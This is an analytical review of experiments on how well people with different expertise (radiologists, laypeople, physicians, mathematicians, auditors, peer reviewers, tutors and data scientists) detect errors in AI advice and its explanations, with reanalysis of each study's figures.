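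That difference of about 7 points accounts for the chain of thought's entire 7.2-point advantage over the standard output. About 4.5 of those points arose because the model gave more right answers when it reasoned step by step, and the rest because radiologists accepted right answers more readily. Correcting the model's errors contributed about the same amount in both groups.

Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways of adjusting for differences in the model's accuracy. In a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high for radiologists given a chain of thought as for those given the standard output. This is evidence that the format itself mattered, but the analysis combines the model's right and wrong diagnoses, so the odds would also have risen if the chain of thought had only made radiologists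 more willing to accept right ones.

In the second attempt, the researchers kept only the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 94.0% with a chain of thought and 95.8% with a differential diagnosis. The chain of thought no longer had a significant effect. The researchers fairly object that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference, but the formats also gave answers of different quality in those cases.

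The chain of thought might still help radiologists catch errors. The model was wrong in only four cases with a chain of thought and five with the standard output, and they were not all the same cases. If the errors in the chain-of-thought group were harder to spot, radiologists could follow the model's errors equally often in both groups even if the chain of thought helped.

The differential diagnosis group gives clearer evidence that format can affect whether people catch an error. Radiologists in this group followed most of the model's wrong first suggestions. The first suggestion was right in 65% of cases and the full list included the right diagnosis in 80%, so in three of the seven cases with a wrong first suggestion, the right diagnosis was lower on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility.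 This could explain the other four cases but not these three, where the radiologists only had to choose a different item.

In the same experiment, radiologists accepted correct diagnoses about equally often whether the chain of thought contained errors (94.0%) or not (90.8%). They may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed them and kept the diagnosis because the images supported it. An auditor who noticed the errors would have caught the flawed reasoning even while accepting the diagnosis, but nobody asked the radiologists to report problems with the reasoning.

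### General and specialised radiologists

If specialist knowledge helps people use a chain of thought, radiologists should benefit most from one in their own field. Spitzer and colleagues compared 57 general radiologists on all 20 cases with 66 specialised radiologists on the cases that matched their specialty, such as neuroradiologists on brain scans. Among the general radiologists, those with a chain of thought did better than those with a differential diagnosis, and their advantage over the standard output was borderline significant (p = 0.0504). Among the specialised radiologists, compared with no AI, the chain of thought raised accuracy by 13.0 points and the standard output raised it by 7.9.

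The researchers conclude that the advantage of the chain of thought over the differential diagnosis holds for both groups. The results support that, but they are weak evidence on whether specialists gain more or less than generalists. Participants could name several fields, so at least 22 of the 101 radiologists belong to both groups. The groups also read different sets of cases. In addition, the researchers compared overall accuracy, which rises when radiologists accept more right answers. Testing whether specialists catch more of the model's errors would require comparing how often each group followed wrong diagnoses on the same cases. This experiment has too few errors for that, because the chain-of-thought format included four wrong diagnoses and only some of them fall in any one specialty.

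## Laypeople, students and physicians judging skin diagnoses

Everyone in the radiology experiments had some training in medicine or radiography. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, also tested people with no such training, who increasingly turn to AI for medical advice. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title.

The 623 laypeople judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. A tutorial had taught them the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma: asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a diameter larger than a pencil eraser, and evolution over time. The 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students had the harder task of typing in the name of a skin disease, with up to three guesses, from a photograph without patient history. Most of their cases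 showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease, that doctors tend to diagnose less accurately on dark skin.

Each participant judged 12 images. The AI was wrong on exactly two of the images each layperson saw, and on an average of 2.5 of those each physician or student saw. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four formats. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three also saw either a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a written rationale. Half of the experimental groups answered alone and then again with the AI's output. The other half saw the output from the start and then reconsidered their answer with it hidden.

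GPT-4V wrote the rationales for diagnoses made by the researchers' own classifier. The prompt asked only for features that fitted the diagnosis, so GPT-4V had no opportunity to say that the diagnosis looked wrong. As in the study by Kayser and colleagues, the model that wrote the rationales had no information about how the classifier had reached its answer.

The published abstract, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, gives the same numbers of laypeople and physicians as the preprint. Xu repeated the main results for laypeople in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from his department, Columbia DBMI. The preprint gives the detailed figures.

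### Laypeople objected less but judged no better

Laypeople were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% of the time with the AI. Nearly all the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose 11.1 points, compared with 0.5 points for melanomas. The table shows how accuracy changed in each format.

| What laypeople saw | AI right | AI wrong | Estimated d′ | Estimated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
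| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The written rationale produced both the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. With only two possible answers, both come from people agreeing with the AI more often. The last two columns give estimates of how well people told right predictions from wrong ones (d′) and how much suspicion they needed before disagreeing (c). These estimates assume that every group started at 69.7% accuracy, both on images the AI got right and on those it got wrong.

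On these estimates, the format made no difference to d′, and the written rationale only raised the threshold for objecting. The images the AI got wrong may have been harder for people too, but that would not change the conclusion. If laypeople started at 55% on those images, d′ would be between 0.64 and 0.67 in all four formats.

The statistical tests fit this reading, although the evidence is not overwhelming. Adding a written rationale to the prediction did not significantly increase either the gain in accuracy from right advice (p = 0.18) or the loss from wrong advice (p = 0.11). Together, though, the two effects significantly widened the gap between accuracy with right and wrong advice (p = 0.035).

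Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026) that a wrong model hurts laypeople more than a right one helps them. Much of this difference arises because laypeople, before seeing the AI, would already have agreed with about 70% of its right predictions but only about 30% of its wrong ones, so wrong predictions gave them far more chances to switch. With a written rationale, they switched to the AI's answer, on net, in about 44% of initial disagreements when it was right (13.4 ÷ 30.3) and 30% when it was wrong (21.1 ÷ 69.7).

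Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, so the rationale would raise average accuracy if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation weights a missed melanoma and a needless appointment equally, although a missed melanoma is worse for the patient.

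Three dermatologists also rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, laypeople gained about 11 points more from a written rationale than from a heatmap, and about 9 points more than from similar images. When the AI was wrong but the explanation was good, they lost 12 points more with a rationale than with a heatmap. A good rationale for a wrong diagnosis poses the same problem as the misleading cases in the chest X-ray study, but these laypeople had only a short checklist to help them spot the error.

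### A harmless mole that fits the checklist

The rationales seldom contained an outright false statement. More often, GPT-4V cited features that were only partly present or hard to make out. In one case, the photograph showed a dysplastic naevus, a benign mole with an irregular appearance. The classifier labelled it a melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the label by writing, "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

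This sentence may well be true, and laypeople had just learned that asymmetry is a sign of melanoma. But the tutorial's checklist describes melanomas and doesn't include how often harmless moles look the same, so a reader can't tell how strongly the asymmetry suggests melanoma.

Suppose that 80% of melanomas and 60% of irregular moles are asymmetrical, and that a lesion is equally likely to be either. Seeing asymmetry then raises the chance of melanoma only from 50% to 57% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6)). A reader who thinks that 10% of harmless moles are asymmetrical would put the chance at 89% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1)). These figures are invented, but they show how two people can accept the same true sentence and draw very different conclusions from it. A dermatologist who knows that the feature is weak evidence can reject the diagnosis without finding an error in the sentence.

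The rationale also left out criteria that the mole did not meet, because the prompt told GPT-4V to follow the ABCDE rule but skip any criterion without visual evidence. For a small mole of a single colour, the reader would see a short list of reasons for diagnosing melanoma and no mention that the mole failed the diameter and colour criteria. Xu and colleagues suggest that naming a feature, such as an irregular border, can also lead people to see an ambiguous edge as irregular. A layperson who rechecks the photograph may therefore see what the rationale described.

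### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

The physicians appeared to resist the AI's errors. When its prediction was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points in any format, and no change was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise. In Zewe's article, Xu says that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it.

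In this experiment, however, the physicians' own diagnosis was usually wrong. Without AI, their first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases, and one of their three choices was right in 16.1%. They were diagnosing from a single photograph, so these low scores are weak evidence of how well they diagnose real patients. But the low scores create a floor effect, because a physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another loses no accuracy.

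Wrong advice could lower the physicians' accuracy by at most about 11.5 points, compared with almost 70 for the laypeople, so it is fairer to compare the share of right answers each group lost. Laypeople lost about 21% with the prediction alone (14.6 ÷ 69.7) and 30% with a written rationale. If physicians had lost the same shares, their accuracy would have fallen by 2.4 to 3.5 points.

The experiment was too small to detect such a drop within each format. If the eight groups were equal in size, about 19 physicians in each format answered before seeing the AI. They saw an average of 2.5 wrong AI predictions each, so together they would have started with five or six right answers on those cases. At the laypeople's rate, they would have lost one or two of them. The physicians may have been resilient, but their accuracy would have looked much the same if they had followed wrong advice as readily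 as laypeople did.

The results for correct advice don't have this problem, because the physicians had plenty of room to improve. The AI raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points overall. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and the written rationale least (17.7 points), but the difference was not significant.

### Dermatologists also followed wrong advice

In an earlier experiment, *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024), 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs. They gave up to three diagnoses, saw an AI suggestion without an explanation, and could then make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it.

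Without AI help, the dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right in 27% of cases and the primary care physicians' in 14%. A wrong AI suggestion lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in both groups, which was not statistically significant. Doctors replaced a right leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. But when all of their own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists made the AI's wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time, and primary care physicians 14%. These changes did not affect accuracy because they replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

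The dermatologists were about twice as accurate as the primary care physicians, but both groups adopted wrong suggestions at fairly similar rates when they had not found the right diagnosis themselves. One reason may be that the dermatologists' 10% comes from harder images, since it includes only those a specialist had failed to diagnose. Another may be that recognizing the disease in the photograph, rather than training in general, protects a doctor from wrong suggestions. A dermatologist who does not recognize a rash may have little basis for rejecting a plausible name for it.

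Groh and colleagues also found that doctors accepted the same suggestion more often when it came from a more accurate AI system. They used two systems, one right 47% of the time and the other 84%, and told doctors the correct diagnosis after each image. On the 236 images where both systems made the same prediction, dermatologists added it to their diagnoses 40% of the time with the weaker system and 47% with the stronger one. The rates for primary care physicians were 54% and 61%. The doctors had presumably learned from the feedback which kind of system they were using. Doctors also made the suggestion their leading diagnosis nine percentage points less often when the button for doing so was at the bottom.

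*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) is a better test of whether wrong advice lowers experts' accuracy, because its participants' unaided accuracy had further to fall. The 302 participants, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, sorted pigmented spots and growths into seven types. They were right 63.6% of the time alone and 77.0% of the time when they saw the AI's probability for each type.

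The researchers then gave 155 participants altered probabilities that ranked a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis highest. The AI's help had previously produced a median gain of 9.5%, but the faulty probabilities produced a median loss of 6.3%. People at every level of experience were susceptible. Only 14 of these participants had more than ten years' experience, so the size of the loss among the most experienced is uncertain. A random wrong diagnosis should also be easier to reject than a real AI error, because an AI tends to confuse conditions that look alike.

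With the AI's normal probabilities, the least experienced participants still changed their first diagnosis more often than the experts did (26.0% of the time versus 14.7%). Experts who disagreed with the AI changed their minds in 29.8% of cases when they were confident and 53.9% when they were not. Confident experts were usually right, so their confidence was a reasonable guide to when they could ignore the AI. The least experienced participants tended to accept advice that contradicted their first diagnosis even when they were confident.

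### Who counts as deferential

As a second measure of resilience, Xu and colleagues labeled participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. Because each person saw few wrong predictions, this label doesn't distinguish someone who followed the AI from someone who made mistakes independently.

Among physicians, the label "deferential" mostly reflects how hard the task was. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still miss both of two given cases about 78% of the time (0.885²), and could then be labelled deferential. For a layperson with 69.7% accuracy who also ignored the AI, the chance of missing both is only about 9% (0.303²).

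The label also creates a false link between deference and low skill, because it is given to people who got two particular images wrong. Deferential laypeople had been right 65.8% of the time on their own, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Zewe reports as a general finding that the most deferential users did worst without AI, and the researchers worry that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead. Suppose, however, that a group of laypeople were all equally skilled and all ignored the AI. By chance, 9% of them would miss both of the images that the AI got wrong. They would average about 58% over all 12 images, and the others about 71%, a gap of 13 points. The observed gap of about seven points is therefore no evidence that less skilled laypeople defer more.

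Medical students are a fairer comparison for the physicians than laypeople are, because the students and physicians did the same task. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 13.0. It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease, whether they were students or physicians.

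Giving both groups the same task removes the difference between answering yes or no and naming a disease, but students who were less accurate than physicians would still receive the label more often, because they would miss more of these cases by themselves. If everyone had ignored the AI, an accuracy of 7.8% among students would have produced the whole difference of 6.7 points (0.922² is 85%, compared with 78% for physicians). The researchers recorded each diagnosis before and after the AI's suggestion, so they should already have the data to settle the question by counting how often each group changed its diagnosis to the AI's wrong one, as Groh and colleagues did.

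The preprint's figures do not show that resilience rose steadily with experience, although Columbia DBMI's article states that it "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The share of deferential participants was 16.4 percentage points lower among those with 10 to 20 years of experience than among those with one to three years, but only 3.1 points lower among those with more than 20. The last figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 26.7 points lower to 20.5 points higher.

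A short test of arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers was a clearer predictor of deference. In one puzzle, participants work out how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages if 10 printers need 10 seconds for 10 pages. Each additional point on the test was associated with a 4.4-percentage-point lower share of deferential participants (p < 0.001), after adjustment for medical role, skin knowledge and experience. People who stop to check an obvious answer to a puzzle may also check an obvious diagnosis, which would help them apply what they know. But some participants may have scored higher simply because they took the experiment more seriously.

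### Seeing the AI's answer first

A physician who sees the AI's diagnosis before forming an opinion may anchor on it, looking for signs that support it and failing to consider alternatives. A written rationale could make this worse because it also gives the physician specific signs to look for.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, showing the AI first did not significantly change final accuracy. After both rounds, accuracy differed between the two orders by about half a point among laypeople and two points among physicians. The share of deferential laypeople averaged 8.4 points higher when the AI came first, but the difference was not significant in any format.

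Among physicians, deference increased most with written rationales, by 19.0 points. The eight groups averaged 19 physicians each, so this is a difference of three or four people. After adjustment for age, experience and other characteristics, the increase was about 12 points for written rationales (p = 0.15), 10 for heatmaps, 9 for similar images and almost zero for the prediction alone. None of these increases was significant. The comparison is also uneven because people who answered first could see the AI when giving their final answer, while those who saw the AI first could not.

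The preprint nevertheless concluded that showing the AI's output first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, and called the results clear evidence for having clinicians decide first. The published abstract says more cautiously that showing the AI's output first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Columbia DBMI's article still describes the effect on physicians as "particularly strong".

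The mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues also found almost no benefit from having clinicians decide before seeing the AI's advice. Neither experiment proves that the order doesn't matter. Deciding first did not reduce final accuracy in Xu's study, and it gives a hospital a record of the clinician's initial judgment. That record alone could justify adopting the practice, but a hospital should not assume that deciding first will prevent clinicians from following wrong advice.

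### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Primary care physicians may gain little from an explanation based on skin signs they seldom interpret. Dermatologists know those signs well, so an explanation in their vocabulary should give them more to check. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that provides such explanations for melanomas and harmless moles.

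They wanted to close what they call the interpretability gap: a heatmap shows which part of an image a model used, but not which feature in that part. With a faithful explanation that names the feature, people don't have to guess.

The system's explanations agreed closely with dermatologists' own. They increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and trust in the system, compared with AI that gave no explanation. Neither result shows that dermatologists caught more errors.

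A 2025 eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations raised 76 dermatologists' average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) from 79.9% with plain AI to 82.7%. The gain was significant, but only 34 of them improved, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. The dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI, so they may have been examining those images more carefully.

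This overall gain does not show whether the explanations helped dermatologists reject wrong predictions or only led them to accept more correct ones. The same is true of the result for radiologists who read a chain of thought.

Explanations in familiar terms also have a limit that more training cannot remove. If a system's explanations can include only recognized signs of melanoma, they cannot show that the system responded to the photograph's colour balance, as some classifiers in DeGrave's audit did. They might also be unable to describe a genuine sign that dermatologists tend to overlook.

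When Tschandl and colleagues' network diagnosed pigmented actinic keratosis, a growth caused by years of sun exposure, its Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted the skin around the growth more than they did for other diagnoses. That skin is real evidence, because actinic keratoses always occur on sun-damaged skin, but an auditor who treats highlighting outside the lesion as a warning would have suspected a shortcut. After the researchers taught medical students to look for sun damage around the growth, the share of these growths that the students diagnosed correctly rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

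## Which kind of knowledge catches errors outside medical imaging

The medical students in Tschandl's study made better diagnoses after learning one fact about sun-damaged skin, but readers can catch some errors without specialist knowledge. If a report lists three costs of £20 each and gives a total of £80, anyone who can add can find the mistake. This is an error of form, meaning one that a reader can find using only the document. Contradictions and arguments that assume their own conclusion are also errors of form. To find an error of fact, a reader must know or look up something the document doesn't contain.

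### Flawed proofs of true theorems

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) reports an experiment with 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University. Each person judged whether six short proofs were valid while a camera tracked their eye movements. All six theorems were true, so nobody could reject a proof because its conclusion was false. The experiment therefore tested whether people notice bad reasoning behind a right answer, which most AI studies do not test.

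Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes. One was meant to show that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n, but its second line stated that n = 3m for some whole number m, which is the claim to be proved. Another proof of the same theorem also had errors of form, combining a slip in the algebra with a contradiction.

The third flawed proof concerned prime numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5 and 13. It included the false claim that every number with this remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. The number 21 is a counterexample, since it leaves a remainder of 1 but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave 3. This is an error of fact, but a reader who doesn't know the fact can find the error by trying a few numbers.

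| Proof | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Students who rejected it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra slip and contradiction | 12 | 9 |
| Assumes its conclusion | 12 | 7 |
| False claim about primes | 12 | 10 |
| Three proofs of debatable validity | 5, 7 and 6 | 7, 14 and 7 |

The mathematicians always rejected the clearly flawed proofs. The students rejected these 48% of the time and the debatable ones 52% of the time, so there is no sign that they could tell the two apart.

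The students probably knew enough mathematics to do better. They had completed two semesters of proof-based courses, and the proofs about divisibility by 3 need little more than school algebra. They spent about as long on the six proofs as the mathematicians did, but 55% of their reading time went to formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, and Inglis and Alcock suggest that they were working out why each line followed from the one before. Of the four conditions, the students seem to have failed mainly the one that requires applying their knowledge.

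An earlier experiment, described in Weber's *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008), supports this reading. Eight undergraduates judged four of these proofs no better than chance, then improved when an interviewer's questions made them reflect. The paper also describes a study in which 13 mathematics students judged a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two gave a sound mathematical reason. Some of the Loughborough students' rejections may also have been lucky.

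Weber's own experiment gives some idea of how widely mathematical expertise applies. He asked eight mathematicians, none of them specialists in number theory, to think aloud while judging the same four number theory proofs and then some harder ones. They were still unanimous about two of the four, and only one or two dissented on each of the other two. They sometimes checked a step by trying examples, which works even in fields a mathematician has never studied. These proofs were elementary, however, and a research paper in number theory would demand much more specialised knowledge.

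Experts disagree more about what a proof may leave out. One of the debatable proofs at Loughborough went straight from "n² is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". The step is correct because 3 is prime, but it would fail with 4, since 6² is a multiple of 4 and 6 is not. Seven mathematicians rejected this proof and five accepted it. They may all have seen the gap and differed about whether a reader should have to fill it. *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) found a strong consensus among 94 mathematicians about typical proofs, but disagreement about a visual proof and a computer-assisted one. An AI study that scores experts against a single answer key could count such differences in standards as failures to detect an error.

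### Planted errors in audits and medical papers

Outside mathematics, researchers often don't know how many errors there were to find. In a report on a study of 2,047 companies, NC State describes one measure of a financial audit's quality, which is how often the audited statements later need correcting. Errors that nobody ever discovers make an audit look better on this measure than it was. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in advance.

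Financial auditors distinguish mechanical errors from conceptual ones, which roughly matches the division between form and fact. A total that doesn't match its column is a mechanical error, and choosing a test that can't establish whether a company's stock exists is a conceptual one. The advice in auditing literature is for senior staff to look for mechanical errors and the managers above them to look for conceptual ones. *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* tested this advice with 35 managers and 39 seniors, who reviewed a realistic set of audit records. Half of them looked only for their assigned kind of error, and the other half looked for both kinds.

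The specialised reviewers took longer and had a higher error rate, according to the Journal of Accountancy. This may be because the two kinds of error provide clues to each other. If a company has counted next year's sales as this year's, the first sign may be a mismatched invoice date, which a manager ignoring mechanical details could miss. Or the reviewers may have been unused to working this way, since surveys suggest that full reviews are common.

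The experiment divided work by kind of error, not by industry. Any financial auditor can check a bank's arithmetic, but judging whether the bank has set aside enough money for bad loans requires knowing how often loans like its own default. Industry knowledge should therefore help mostly with errors of fact.

Journal reviewers are supposed to have general training in research methods and knowledge of a field. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers had planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each paper. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33% of those planted. Individual results varied widely, and *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation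 of 1.9 errors for the first paper. *The Peer Review Process* describes a similar experiment from 1998 in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors.

These rates probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because someone who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. But underreporting can't explain why many reviewers failed to recommend rejection. The most frequently reported error was biased randomization, meaning that the way patients were assigned to treatments favoured one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

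Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. This roughly fits the distinction between form and fact. A reviewer who has learned the principle once can recognise biased randomization in any trial, but needs to know the field to notice that a paper misrepresents earlier research. The experiment didn't compare reviewers inside and outside their own fields, so it can't confirm this explanation.

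Short training courses made little difference to the reviewers' detection rates. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

Software can find some errors of form without any knowledge of medicine, just as it can check a proof written in a formal language. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* describes an algorithm that examines the table comparing patient groups at the start of a trial and flags groups that differ more, or less, than random assignment should produce. Some flagged tables contained ordinary mistakes. Others were sound but compared patients who had responded to a treatment with those who had not, and such groups naturally differ. To tell these tables from the faulty ones, a person had to understand the study well enough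 to recognise that the patients had not been assigned to the groups at random.

### Wrong explanations for bird identifications

Different errors in a written explanation of a photograph can require very different knowledge to catch. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) had 136 people with different levels of birdwatching expertise identify species from photographs. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with either a written description or similar pictures as the explanation. The researchers varied the correctness of the explanation independently of the correctness of the answer.

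Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues give examples of these combinations in *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. In one, the AI correctly identifies a cerulean warbler but describes its head as grey. In another, it wrongly identifies a bird as an American goldfinch but correctly describes it as a "small yellow bird with black and white wings". Anyone with a clear photograph can check the colour of a head. Rejecting the goldfinch identification takes more knowledge, because the description may be true of the bird in the picture. The auditor has to know which other yellow birds have such wings and how to tell them apart.

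Incorrect explanations made people less accurate, and Baer and colleagues report in their review of the experiment that non-experts were affected most. But this doesn't prove that the experts noticed more of the bad explanations. An experienced birdwatcher who recognises a cerulean warbler can keep the right answer without reading the description. A beginner has less knowledge to rely on and may abandon a right answer because the description doesn't match.

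A bad explanation can do harm even when readers need no subject knowledge to spot its errors. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment with logic puzzles in which inconsistent written explanations had similar effects, although a careful reader could have found the inconsistencies by logic alone. In another experiment, people classified buildings by architectural style. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate when working with the AI and worse at classifying buildings on their own afterwards. An auditor who misses false reasoning may therefore learn from it and become less able to catch the next fault.

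Even people who notice a bad explanation may not treat it as a warning. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier study in which most participants who saw a correct AI decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two rather than immediately doubt the decision. Participants were more likely to question the decision when its visual and written explanations contradicted each other, which is an error of form.

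An auditor can also have too little evidence to catch an error. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the AI mistakes that its participants most often failed to reject. They included a California gull labelled as a western gull and a fish crow labelled as an American crow. Birdwatchers usually separate the two crows by their calls. A photograph doesn't include the call, so an expert can at most recognize that they should withhold judgment.

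### Tutors who rejected correct advice

Chen and colleagues' own experiment seems to show expertise doing harm. They recruited 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. "Good job" is weak praise, for example, because it doesn't mention what the student did. Everyone completed a short lesson on effective praise and then judged 20 examples with each of five screen designs. One design showed no AI advice. The other four showed GPT-4's verdict, alone or with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. The verdict was right for 16 of the 20 examples.

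The table compares the two groups without AI and with only the AI's verdict. The last two rows are estimates from the group averages, which count disagreement with the AI as an objection.

| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 20.6% | 13.4% |
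| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.62 | 0.90 |

From the estimates, the novices and the experts appear equally poor at telling the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones, and the experts, who were tutors, appear just more willing to disagree with it. This is a simpler account than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that novices rely on the AI too much and experts too little.

That readiness lowered their accuracy because the AI was usually right. In every 20 examples, the tutors rejected about 1.2 more correct verdicts than the non-tutors did and only about 0.4 more incorrect ones. If the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time, the same habit would have made the tutors more accurate than the non-tutors.

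Without AI, the tutors did no better than the non-tutors, so they weren't really experts at this task. The short lesson may have given everyone the rule they needed. The tutors were also much younger, averaging 22 compared with 39, so their profession may not explain the difference in how they treated the advice. The experiment is evidence that people with relevant training can be more willing to object without being better at it. It doesn't show what happens when an auditor knows more than others about the task.

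Written reasons made both groups follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, as they had with the laypeople judging skin lesions. Highlighted phrases had no significant effect on either kind of mistake. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy, although explanations raised the average time per example from 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and 13.

### Experts who didn't check the data analysis

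In Ma and colleagues' study of the AI coding agent, expertise was more clearly related to understanding, though not reliably. The researchers classified eight of the 20 professionals as data science experts and the other 12 as novices. After the main task, they asked participants what their models predicted, what information the models used and whether there was leakage, the circular prediction described earlier. Experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%.

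Expertise raised the highest scores but not the lowest. One expert scored 100% and no novice scored above 60%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of the low scorers gave the work to three additional AI agents, did not look at their intermediate steps and ran out of time before reviewing the result. This expert could presumably have recognised leakage but never examined the code that contained it.

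The groups are so small that the 29-point difference between their averages is very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from about −9 to 67 points. The groups differed less in how often they avoided the error. Of the participants whose notebooks presented a trained model, seven of nine novices and four of six experts had leakage. The only two people who noticed or explicitly avoided the problem were expert data scientists.

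Ma and colleagues then had everyone review a plan and a finished notebook without AI. Both addressed a different question, whether employees' use of an AI assistant was related to how they worked together. The researchers had planted five flaws in the text of both, such as dropping the employees who never used the assistant. Three more flaws appeared only in the notebook, and finding them required checking a claim against the code or the results.

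The participants found 51% of the flaws stated in the text, but they had two chances to notice each one. In the notebook alone, they found 28% of those flaws and 5% of the flaws that required a check. Nobody noticed that the text claimed a cleaning step the code didn't perform, or that the write-up never reported the main result, that the correlations were close to zero. The notebook printed them as about −0.005, while the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean.

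These two are errors of form, because everything needed to find them was in the notebook. Any data scientist knows that −0.005 is almost zero, yet every participant, including all eight experts, missed the omission. An auditor can easily recognise an error of form by comparing the two conflicting parts, but may never make the comparison. The instructions may have contributed, since they told participants to read the notebook and said they needn't run the code.

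People's jobs also influenced what they looked for. Designers questioned the purpose of the analysis and focused on the charts, product managers asked who would read it, and data scientists and software engineers looked first at the method. A designer may therefore catch a misleading chart that a statistician misses. Sorting people into experts and novices hides these differences, because a novice in statistics can be an expert on another part of the same document.

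### Knowing the subject and knowing how models fail

An auditor who knows how AI models fail can look for likely faults without knowing much about the subject. For instance, language models sometimes invent citations. A lawyer who knows the cases in her field may realise that a cited case doesn't exist. Someone with no legal training who knows about invented citations can find the same fault by searching for the case. But if the case exists and the model has misread it, that person may not notice the error.

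The two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate in the data-science study because its subject matter was itself a predictive model. Leakage is both a standard topic in data science and a common way for models to fail. The measure of expertise also combined the two, averaging 28 answers about participants' skills, including seven about how often they used AI for a particular kind of work. A participant with a high score may know more statistics, have more practice with AI, or both.

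Baer and colleagues ruled out subject knowledge by having their simulated AI classify artificial graphs unlike anything participants could have studied. After practising on 20 graphs with feedback, some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. An auditor can therefore learn from experience to predict a model's decisions without learning the reasons for them.

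That experiment tested knowledge of one model, whereas the person searching for invented citations knows something about models in general. General knowledge is more useful when it concerns a particular weakness. Knowing only that AI makes mistakes doesn't help an auditor choose which answers to reject. A clinician who knows that image models can read a patient's age from the bones has something to check, though the clinicians in Jabbour's study may not have known this.

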